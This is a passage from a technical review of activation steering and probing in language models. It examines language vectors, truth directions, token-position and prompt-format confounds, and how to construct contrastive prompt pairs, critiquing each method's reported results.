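In-context learning means giving a model a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question. Models often do worse when the examples are in English and the question is in another language. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) tried to close this gap with language vectors. (Kuan-Hao Huang is not the Huang who ran the French experiments.) They tested three models in 19 languages on two sets of maths problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, and on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

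Each of their prompts for computing the vector contained six questions with answers, once in English and once in the target language. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens, took the mean difference between the languages, and added it to the activations when the model was given a new question. For each language, they searched over six layers, four strengths and four prompt positions for applying the vector.

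On MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.9%, compared with 68.2% when the worked examples contained questions in the target language. The smallest average gain was 0.7 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on XNLI. The Llama result may be slightly overstated. Kirtane and Huang say they chose the settings on separate validation data, but in all 12 languages the reported accuracy equals the best result among the four places they compared for applying the vector, which would be unlikely with settings chosen that way. Always applying the vector to the worked examples gave 65.6% on average, though that figure leaves out Japanese.

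They also compared averaging over all tokens with using only the last token. In Llama on MGSM, vectors from all tokens raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while vectors from the last token lowered it by 1.1. One would expect this if information about the language is spread over the whole prompt. The maths prompts also end in the same number in both languages, so the last token is probably an especially poor choice here.

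A control with random vectors makes the gains look less impressive. On XNLI, random vectors with their own search over settings recovered between a third and almost three quarters of the improvement:

| Model | No steering | Random vector | Language vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.7% | 73.4% | 74.7% |

The language vectors did better in every model, but by only 0.2 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a vector has captured the language.

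The source of the translated text mattered too. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from one task usually worked about as well on another, but vectors from MSVAMP, a set of maths problems, cut the average accuracy on XNLI from 75% to 48%. Kirtane and Huang suggest that these vectors contained mathematical patterns, but that can't be the whole explanation, because vectors from MGSM, another set of maths problems, caused no such drop. In Llama, vectors from ordinary translated sentences helped slightly on both sets of maths problems but lowered the average on XNLI from 61.4% to 58.9%. If translation isolated a single language direction, the choice of text should matter much less.

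### Does the vector represent a language?

A clean split shows that the prompts in the two languages differ consistently, but translation changes many things at once. Chinese text uses a different script from English. Text in languages that were rare in the training data usually breaks into more tokens per word. German capitalises all its nouns, and Marinov and colleagues found that directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capitalisation. These differences are confounds because they appear in every pair for a given language switch.

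Differences in script can't fully explain the separation. All eight languages in the study by Marinov and colleagues use the Latin alphabet, and most of them still separated at least partly. Kirtane and Huang found that their vectors for Hindi and Urdu, two closely related languages with different scripts, were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Script doesn't determine the length of the vector either. Basque shares the Latin alphabet with English, but in Llama the vector from English to Basque had a length of 1.83, while the one to Russian had a length of only 1.20. Serbian would allow a direct test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a pair could contain the same sentence in each script.

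The choice of English as the common starting point adds another confound. Suppose that the average activations for English, French and German are e, f and g, three vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. The vectors from English to French and from English to German then have a cosine similarity of

(f − e)·(g − e) / (‖f − e‖ ‖g − e‖) = 0.5

even though French and German have nothing in common in this example. They overlap because both vectors lead away from English. This may be part of the reason why Kirtane and Huang's vectors for Turkish, Basque and Japanese had similarities of around 0.7. Subtracting the average over many languages, as Sterz and colleagues do, avoids making English the reference point.

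Even vectors that point towards the right language can represent different things. *Translation Heads* (2026) computed language vectors from the outputs of single attention heads and checked which words they favoured. In one small Gemma model, the vector from English to French favoured common French words such as "à", "la" and "que". In a larger one, the vector from English to Portuguese favoured "Brazilian", "Portuguese" and "Brazil". The first vector seems to push the model towards writing in French, while the second seems to represent, at least partly, the topic of Brazil.

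The language of the prompt can also differ from the language of the answer. Sterz and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 answered a French question in French despite an instruction to answer in German. Huang noticed something similar in Llama-2-7B-chat, whose activations clearly separated English from French questions, although it sometimes answered French questions in English. The activations evidently encoded the language of the question, but this didn't determine the language of the reply.

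Vectors computed from the input can still change the output. Sterz and colleagues used vectors computed only from translated text to reduce the number of answers in the wrong language. However, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that SAE directions that mainly affect the output steer better than those that mainly respond to the input.

Huang's experiments include a more direct comparison of the two languages, using four sets of prompts:

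| Set | Language of the question | Added request | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | none | English |
| B | French | none | French |
| C | English | answer in French | French |
| D | French | answer in English | English |

Huang trained classifiers to tell A from B, A from C, and B from D, and all were accurate. The A–B and A–C weights pointed in quite different directions, even though both pairs look like reasonable ways to find a "French" direction and both could steer the model between English and French. The A–C and B–D weights were fairly similar.

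That similarity is odd if the classifiers had picked up the language of the answer. Going from A to C changes the answer from English to French, but going from B to D changes it from French to English, so the two directions should be roughly opposite. A simple breakdown suggests what happened. Let i be the effect of a French question on the activation, o the effect of an upcoming French answer, and r the effect of having any added request. The differences between the sets are then

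B − A = i + o

C − A = o + r

D − B = r − o

If o and r are at right angles, the last two differences point in similar directions only when r is longer than o. The "answer in French" classifier may therefore have relied mostly on whether a request was present. Classifier weights are a rough guide to such effects, because they also adjust to cancel out unrelated variation, and two accurate classifiers can have quite different weights. The pattern is still a good reason not to treat "written in French" and "asked to answer in French" as two ways of capturing the same concept.

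The same four sets can separate the effects. Subtracting the average of A and D from the average of B and C gives

(B + C)/2 − (A + D)/2 = o

Each side of this subtraction contains one set of English questions, one set of French questions and one set with a request, so only the language of the answer differs, apart from the wording of the requests. That wording doesn't cancel completely because one request is written in English and asks for French, while the other is written in French and asks for English. Including each request in both languages would remove most of the remaining difference.

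## What happens when the two prompts differ only in a fact?

Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Italy" makes a true statement false, but it also changes the country name and everything the model associates with it. The particular fact matters too, because the model may link Paris and France to a capital city and the Eiffel Tower but have no such links for Paris and Italy.

As a rough breakdown, treat the hidden state at the end of the sentence as a sum of four parts. There is one part for the city, one for the country (w), one for the combination of the two (f), and a truth part, which is +t for a true statement and −t for a false one. The city part cancels when we subtract, which leaves

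d = (w_France − w_Italy) + (f_Paris,France − f_Paris,Italy) + 2t

For the earlier Tokyo pair, with Japan and Peru, both bracketed terms are different and only 2t stays the same, so truth is the only part that all true/false pairs share.

Even that part exists only if the model has learned the fact. Suppose both sentences are about a village that never appeared in the training data. The two country names still produce different activations, but the model has no information about which sentence is true, so t is zero and the pair contributes only noise. If the model has learned only half the facts in a dataset, the average signal halves, and under the simple signal-to-noise model the researcher needs about four times as many pairs.

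Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report evidence for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of classifier to tell true statements about animals from false ones, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four scored 1.0 on new statements. When Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which hold no information about animals, the scores on the same statements fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

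### How researchers first found truth directions

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using labels. Each of their pairs contains one question with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One answer is right, but the pair isn't labeled to show which.

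The most obvious difference within each pair is the answer word, so Burns and colleagues remove it. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" prompts from each "Yes" prompt, and do the same for "No". To see why this works, write the original difference for question i as

dᵢ = y + 2eᵢt + nᵢ

Here y is the difference between the two words, nᵢ is noise, and eᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is right and −1 if "No" is. When each answer is right half the time, as in their data, the truth terms 2eᵢt cancel in the average and leave y. Subtracting that average from each difference gives 2eᵢt + nᵢ, which contains truth but not the answer word. An ordinary difference-in-means vector with "Yes" as the positive side would be y, which this method removes. If "Yes" were right for every question, subtracting the average would remove truth too.

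They then train a linear classifier that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" prompt and p⁻ for the "No" prompt. The training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which stops the classifier from assigning every answer a probability of 0.5.

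Across ten datasets and the five models in their main average, this method got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on the right answers. Taking the first principal component of the cleaned differences got 70.1%, so truth was often one of the largest differences left in these near-identical pairs. The unsupervised scores are slightly too high, because the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true" and Burns and colleagues counted whichever choice scored higher.

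The direction also carried over to other tasks, with the method averaging 71.8% on other datasets after training only on Amazon reviews, where the answers are "positive" and "negative". But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that after the subtraction removes the largest difference, the next largest may not correspond to the model's knowledge. Burns and colleagues also note that the model must assess the statement while processing it, and that having the relevant knowledge isn't enough.

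Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used much simpler labelled statements. Their main dataset contains two statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" for each city, one with the right country and one with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that country names would not become a confound. Otherwise, statements ending in "China", for example, might have been mostly true.

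In Llama-2-13B and 70B, the two larger models tested, true and false statements formed separate groups along the first two principal components. The difference between true and false was therefore one of the largest sources of variation, which was possible because the statements shared a template and a topic. The groups separated quickly in the early-middle layers, but later for statements that joined two facts with "and".

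The other two parts of the edit were also visible. Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, true and false statements ending in "China" fell into the same cluster. In the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, statements comparing numbers clustered by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

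### What else can look like truth

The true and false statements in a dataset can differ consistently in more than truth. For simple statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B gives to a statement. For negated statements about cities, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a high probability, so the false statement is the more likely one.

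Marks and Tegmark tested whether their directions only tracked likely text by training probes on text that was unrelated to facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on statements whose truth correlated with probability, but worse than chance on some datasets where it didn't. Probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words in both larger models. Those two datasets seem to share little besides truth or something very close to it.

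That result needed both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published results for a probe trained only on "larger than" statements with a classifier that uses only the wording. On "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier was wrong every time, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes a false statement such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" true. The probe was right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in the 70B model. Since 7% is far below chance, the 13B probe was tracking something consistent, though probably something closer to the order of the two numbers than to truth.

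Marks and Tegmark also steered with their directions. They asked Llama-2-13B to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added or subtracted a vector computed from statements about cities. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labels false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. The difference-in-means vector scored 0.77 for making false statements look true and 0.90 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although it classified the same statements about equally well.

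This test can't separate truth from probability well, because the two have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish dataset. The vector from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, which weakens what seems like good evidence that the difference-in-means vector represents truth. Testing the difference-in-means vector on negated statements would be more informative.

### Do truth directions carry over to other statements?

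Bao and colleagues tested negation in eight Llama models. They trained classifiers on ordinary statements about six topics, then tested them on the same statements with "not" inserted. In the Llama-2-7B models, the classifiers failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its chat version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but they set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

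Layer choice may explain part of this pattern. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, classifiers trained on statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the classifiers from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

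They also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along a stable one. At layer 7, the reversing direction held about 38% and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each held about a third, and in later layers the stable direction held more. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so the failures there might have vanished a few layers later. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in Llama-2-13B when they compared the directions separating true from false in ordinary and negated statements about cities. The two directions were opposite in the early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same.

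Changing the wording around a statement can also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement about a city, and the resulting directions were almost at right angles to those from the statements alone. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth probes got worse after superficial changes to how a statement was presented, across several models, datasets and types of probe.

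How well a truth classifier transfers between tasks depends on what the model has to do to judge the statement. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments at layer 25, a classifier trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated and combined ones. But a classifier trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on similar statements listing five cities. A classifier trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about truth, but along another direction.

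Longer sums were harder still. A classifier trained on sums with two operations scored less than 0.65 on sums with three. When the question "Is the following correct?" came first, even a classifier trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new ones. If the model can't work out the answer, there may be no truth part to find, as with the unknown village. Poulis and colleagues note that the harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

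Results on question answering are mixed. Bao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to generate 20 answers to each question in a trivia test, and 55% of the answers were correct. A classifier trained on simple statements accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. So the truth direction helped, but many of the accepted answers were wrong.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used right and wrong answers to compute a vector for each of three question sets in five models. The sets covered school science, biology and common misconceptions. No two vectors from the same model had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most similarities were within 0.17 of zero. The paper presents this as evidence that each type of task has its own direction.

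Noise could produce the same result. Suppose two tasks share the same truth direction u, but independent noise reduces each task's vector to a cosine similarity of 0.4 with u. The expected similarity between the two vectors would then be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. To test for this, one can compute two vectors from separate halves of each dataset. If the vectors agree closely within each task but still disagree between tasks, the directions are different.

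Noise alone does not explain every case of low similarity, since the classifiers that failed on negation and five-city lists worked well on their own tasks. Researchers disagree about whether there is also a general truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on a mixture of tasks and found that they did much worse on a task left out of the mixture. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested five types of truth, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type often failed on another, but probes trained on all five together worked well.

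These findings may be compatible. A probe trained on every type of truth can learn a direction that suits all of them, whereas the training mixture in the 2025 experiment excluded the test task. The earlier paper also differs in studying whether a model's own answers are correct rather than whether a statement in the prompt is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes that general and specific truth directions coexist and reports that the specific ones steer better. Pairs about cities may therefore give an excellent direction for statements about cities and a poor one for anything else.

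### Two competing answers to the same question

A factual edit can also involve something other than truth. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) studied questions with several acceptable answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. Models often favour one answer in English and another in German. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would if they were asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

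Both prompts in each pair contain the same English multiple-choice question, with the options in random order. The positive prompt ends with the model's top answer in the other language, and the negative prompt ends with its top answer in English. Manev read the hidden state at the answer token in each prompt and averaged the differences across pairs. For each language, Manev tried 48 layers and 15 strengths on validation questions, then tested the best setting on new questions.

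To measure success, Manev asked every question repeatedly and compared the distribution of English answers with the distribution in the other language. The distance between them runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they share no answers. The table gives the results when Manev paired every English answer with every different answer from the other language. The persona prompt told the model to answer as a typical person from the country would.

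| Language | No change | Steering | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.396 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

Steering helped, but prompting helped more. Manev also tried two other ways of combining the answers. Steering reduced the distance in eight of the nine tests, but only three reductions were statistically significant, partly because each test had only about 8 to 25 subjects per language. The best settings ranged from layer 24 to layer 47 and from a strength of 2 to 30, so no single combination of layer and strength worked reliably.

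On ordinary facts that needed no correction, steering with the vectors also changed the answers about five times as much as prompting did, usually for the worse. In one test, the Bulgarian vector made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36.

Manev then asked about everyday culture, such as whether dinner is at about 7 or 10 in the evening. Without steering or the persona prompt, the model chose the answer typical of the other country 32.7% of the time. Steering raised this only to 33.3%, while the persona prompt raised it to 86.0%.

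The problem may be the concept itself rather than the use of near-identical pairs. Both answers can be true, so the pairs don't consistently differ in truth. In each pair, one answer is more popular in, for example, German, but the model may not represent this in the same way for a chess player's citizenship and a singer's occupation. The gains on new questions suggest that the vector captured something the pairs had in common, but this could be as narrow as a tendency towards certain countries or jobs. Manev didn't report how well the difference vectors agreed with one another, so we can't tell from the results whether the vector was noisy or captured the wrong thing.

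### Why comparing language pairs with fact pairs proves little

The French–English pairs and the true–false pairs differ in concept as well as in edit size, so comparing the clean split between French and English with the patchy transfer of truth directions doesn't show that small edits cause noise. A French word is a sign of French on its own, whereas the model has to combine "Italy" with "Paris" and recall a fact before its hidden state can represent whether the statement is true. That difference alone could make the language direction cleaner.

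The premise is also doubtful. On simple statements about cities, classifiers separate true from false almost perfectly, matching Huang's classifiers on English and French. Truth directions do worse mainly when the statements change in form or difficulty, which is a different problem from noise in the original pairs.

How cleanly the pairs separate can depend on the concept, even when the edit stays the same size. In Marinov and colleagues' single-word pairs, gender separated more cleanly than most languages did.

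No published experiment seems to have kept the concept fixed and varied only the size of the edit. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) raises a related problem, warning that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task at once, but its experiments are about building prompts that steer a model from one word to another, such as from "treasury" to "bank".

An experiment could start with several hundred facts that the model recalls correctly when tested. One set of pairs would change a single word, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". Another would use the same facts but also reword one of the two statements, for example "Italy is the country where you will find Paris". The experimenter would choose at random whether to reword the true or the false statement, because always rewording the false one would confound wording with truth. Everything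 else would stay the same, including the number of pairs, the layer, the final token and, as far as possible, the length.

The researcher would then compute a vector from each set of pairs and compare how stable the two vectors are between random halves of the data, how well they detect truth in new statements, and how well they steer. If small edits cause noise, the reworded pairs should give the better vector. The signal-to-noise model predicts the opposite, because rewording adds differences unrelated to truth and leaves the signal roughly unchanged.

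The same experiment would be harder to run with languages. Translating more of a sentence into French makes the edit larger, but it also strengthens the signal because the sentence becomes more French.

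## How much do the token position and the prompt format shape the vector?

The same prompts and model can give very different vectors depending on which token's activations the researcher uses. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for about 100 fears, such as a fear of marriage. Steering succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors from one token and 6% of the time with vectors from the next. The prompt format also matters, for example whether a question is open-ended or offers the choices A and B.

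### Before, at and after the edit

The token position where activations are read matters most for near-identical pairs. The difference between the two prompts' activations is zero before the edited word, mostly reflects word identity at that word, and at later tokens contains only what the model has computed from that word and carried forward.

The best position therefore depends on the concept. If the concept is part of the edited word's meaning, as with "happy" and "sad", that word is a good place to read the activations. Whether a statement is true depends on the edited word combined with the rest of the statement, so a later token is usually better. But a token too far from the edit may be almost unaffected by it, as in Merin's digit experiment.

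Averaging over all the tokens doesn't avoid this choice. For example, the difference between "Paris is in France, according to the guidebook" and the same sentence with "Italy" might be 10 units long at the country name and 1 unit long at each of the five tokens after it. Even if those five differences point the same way, the country name contributes twice as much to the average as they do together, so the average would mostly represent the difference between France and Italy.

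Multiple-choice pairs avoid the problem of word identity. Both prompts contain the same question and options and differ only in the final answer, A or B. The researcher reads the hidden state at that letter. If A is the positive answer in half of the pairs and B in the other half, the difference between the letters cancels in the average, leaving the difference between choosing an answer that shows the behaviour and choosing one that doesn't.

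### Reading the chat template

Chat models wrap the user's text in a template of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The tokens after the user's text are convenient places to read activations because they are the same in every prompt and can draw on all of the user's text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of these tokens varies between models, which can change the best position to read.

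Counting a fixed number of tokens from the end is therefore risky. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a study of whether models can tell they are being tested, found that fixed positions often landed on padding or the end-of-text marker. The researchers instead located the closing bracket after the answer letter separately for each model.

Two tokens near the end of the prompt can also represent different concepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in three chat models, instructions grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last instruction token but, at the last template token, by whether the model refused them. A researcher could therefore use the same prompts at both positions and get vectors for two different concepts.

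### Letting attention choose the token

Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention to choose the token automatically. They asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half of the prompts had a prefix that introduced the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens: a marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break.

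They tested 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they asked the steered model five questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers showed the concept. The table gives the success rates for difference-in-means vectors.

| Type of concept | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 75.6% |
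| Love of a place | 72.3% | 8.3% | 15.4% | 24.2% | 77.3% |
| Personas | 39.0% | 12.4% | 48.9% | 27.4% | 60.2% |
| Experts | 9.2% | 14.1% | 43.1% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Moods | 53.9% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Average | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |

No single token works best for every type of concept. The opening marker is by far the best fixed choice for fears and the worst for moods. The pattern was similar with the researchers' main method, a recursive feature machine, which trains a non-linear predictor and takes the direction that most affects the predictor's output. Moving from the opening marker to the closing one raised the success rate for moods from 72.5% to 99.0% and lowered it for fears from 74.5% to 10.3%.

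The attention rule picks a token t separately for each layer l:

tˡ = argmaxₜ maxₚ Σⱼ Aˡₜⱼ(p)

Here A is the attention from token t to token j of the prefix in prompt p. For each of the four template tokens, the researchers add up its attention to the whole prefix in each prompt and use the highest total as the token's score. They then choose the token with the highest score.

The rule makes sense because the template tokens are the same in every prompt, so information about the prefix can reach them only through attention. It also needs no trial steering. Choosing the best fixed token for each type of concept after seeing the results would give an average of 67%, below the 74.4% for the attention rule. This suggests that using different tokens for different layers or individual concepts helps. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several steering strengths and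 kept the best result for each question.

The researchers also tried choosing the token that differed most between prompts with and without the prefix, but this worked less well. They suggest that such differences can have causes unrelated to the concept. For example, adding a prefix changes the position of every later token.

Davarmanesh and colleagues then used attention to improve the training labels. A prefix about a fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but ordinary training gives both prompts a label of 1. They replaced the 1 with the chosen token's total attention to the prefix, and kept 0 for prompts without a prefix. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the recursive feature machine's average success from 78.2% to 94.8%. In Llama-3.1-70B, it lowered success from 83.0% to 72.5%, but with three times as much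 data the two kinds of label performed about equally well. Difference-in-means has no numerical labels to adjust, so this step doesn't apply to it directly.

One side of these prompts contained an extra sentence and the statements differed too, so they were not near-identical pairs. One could apply the same rule to a near-identical pair by measuring attention to the edited word, but the experiments didn't test this.

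### Reading the model's response

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared vectors computed from the prompt with vectors computed from the model's response. They gave three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters the same questions under two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's text. One told the model to show a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other told it to do the opposite. They computed vectors from the last token of the prompt, the last token of the response, and the average over the response.

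GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five behaviours. The average score was about 0.35 without steering. With steering at the layer that did best on validation questions, it was 0.95 for vectors from the last prompt token, 0.89 for vectors from the response average and 0.71 for vectors from the last response token.

The gap between the last prompt token and the response average comes entirely from one behaviour, survival instinct. On the other four behaviours, both average 0.94. The comparison also changes the prompt as well as the position, because the researchers kept the system prompt when they read the last prompt token but removed it before reading the responses. The prompt vector could therefore reflect an explicit description of the behaviour, while the response vectors could reflect the behaviour only as it appeared in the model's own writing.

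The last response token did worst, even though the model can use all the earlier text at that position. This token is often a full stop or an end marker, so the model may mainly represent the end of the text there. Averaging over the response reduces the influence of any one token, but the resulting vector includes every consistent difference between the two sets of responses, such as length or tone.

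An average also varies less than the tokens in it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trains its classifier on response averages but steers single tokens, so a boundary that cleanly separates the averages may do poorly on the tokens.

### How format gets into the vector

Format is a confound whenever it differs consistently between the positive and negative prompts. This happens if all the positive prompts are questions and all the negative ones are statements, if the positive answer is always "Yes" or always option A, or if only one side uses a chat template.

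Using the same format on both sides removes this confound, but the format can still affect the vector. As a rough breakdown, let c be the part of the concept that is the same in every format, f the effect of the format itself, and m the part of the concept that appears only in that format. If the negative prompt shows the opposite of the concept, the two hidden states and their difference are

h⁺ = f + c + m

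h⁻ = f − c − m

d = 2c + 2m

The format effect f cancels but m does not, so if m is large, two formats give different vectors for the same concept even when the pairs match perfectly. When Poulis and colleagues put a question before their statements about cities, it had this kind of effect on the truth direction. But a different direction does not necessarily steer worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that seven types of prompt gave distinct vectors with similar overall performance.

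### Inputs that steer the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about format in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested 40 multiple-choice datasets about models' behaviour and personality in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They read the hidden state at the answer letter and randomised which letter was positive. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", they randomised those too.

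For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the positive answer changed as they increased the steering strength. If the preference fell, the vector was steering the model the wrong way on that question. This happened for almost half of the questions in several datasets, including some where the average effect was positive.

The answer format explained much of this variation in many datasets. Some vectors worked better when the positive answer was A, others when it was B, and most worked better when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors captured these features of the format instead of the behaviour.

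Randomising the letters should remove the average difference between A and B from the vector. But the vector can still affect the two letters' scores differently when the researcher adds it to a new prompt. Suppose it raises the preference for the positive answer by 1 and also raises A relative to B by 1.5. The total effect is then 2.5 when A is the positive answer and −0.5 when B is. The average effect is still 1, but the vector lowers the preference for the positive answer on half of the questions. Reporting the results for each letter separately would reveal this.

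Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the effect was weaker on average. The vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings.

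A vector that works on multiple-choice questions may not work in ordinary writing. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering changed sycophancy in free text as intended, with average scores of 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Vectors from open-ended prompts can also weaken when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors computed from prompts designed to bring out a style, and found that they had much less effect on summaries and emails.

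### Can a vector be independent of format?

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for vectors that stay the same across prompt formats. They tested four Llama and Qwen models on seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, such as "hot → cold", and then a new word to complete.

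They began with function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads that help the model perform a task. To find these heads, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the prompt no longer showed the concept. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They used the heads with the largest effects to build the function vector.

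Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the answer letters weren't the only reason for the difference.

The concept itself could still have the same direction in every format despite this result. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question, so most of each vector must be something that the concepts share. If the concept makes up only a tenth of a vector's squared length, and the rest depends on format, two vectors for the same concept could have a similarity of about 0.1 across formats even if their concept parts were identical. Function vectors are computed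 without subtracting a negative prompt. Subtracting one in the same format would cancel much of the shared part, so a contrastive vector should depend less on format.

To find heads that respond to the concept regardless of format, Opiełka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They scored the head by the rank correlation between these similarities and whether the two prompts shared a concept (1 if they did, 0 if not). A head scored highly if its outputs were similar for antonyms in English, in French and in multiple choice, and less similar for prompts with different concepts. They added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the results concept vectors, but these don't come from positive and negative prompts, so "format-invariant vectors" is a clearer name here. In all four models, the top five heads for these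 vectors included none of the top five for function vectors.

For the steering test, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two English-to-French translations. The models tended to keep translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first concept. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability after steering towards antonyms, in percentage points.

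| Source of the vector | Function vector | Format-invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start a multiple-choice answer, and the one from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words. These effects are better evidence that function vectors mix the concept with its format than the right angles between the vectors are.

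Across the other concepts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost much of it when the formats differed. Format-invariant vectors had smaller effects that varied less. Without any worked examples, they had almost no effect, so they seem to strengthen a concept already present in the prompt rather than introduce one.

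## How should the positive and negative prompts be built?

The negative prompts determine what the subtraction removes from a concept vector. With "The chef is happy" as the positive prompt, subtracting "The chef is sad" removes the chef and whatever "happy" and "sad" have in common, such as describing an emotion, while subtracting "The chef is here" removes the chef but leaves the emotion.

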